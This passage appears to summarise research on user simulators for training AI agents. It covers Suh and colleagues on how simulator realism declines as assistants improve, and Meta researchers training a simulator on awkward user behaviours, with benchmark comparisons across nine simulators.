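A simulator trained on open-ended chats can't simply play the customer in τ-bench, which requires following long instructions and sticking to the facts of an order. The simulator may also become less realistic as the assistant improves, because the assistant starts giving replies unlike any in the recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues suggest starting more of the practice conversations partway through real ones, or collecting new real conversations as the assistant changes.

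Phan and colleagues at Meta used human conversations to train a user simulator for a wider range of tasks. In some of these conversations, users explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. The researchers then trained the simulator on 13 awkward behaviours drawn from those conversations, such as gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question.

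They trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both with nine other simulators in eight environments. The first agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Its simulator may have helped because it was realistic or just because it was more difficult, and the comparison doesn't show which. The team did not test the agents with people. In Suh and colleagues' study, results with unfamiliar simulators agreed with people's preferences, but the study tested only two trained assistants both ways.
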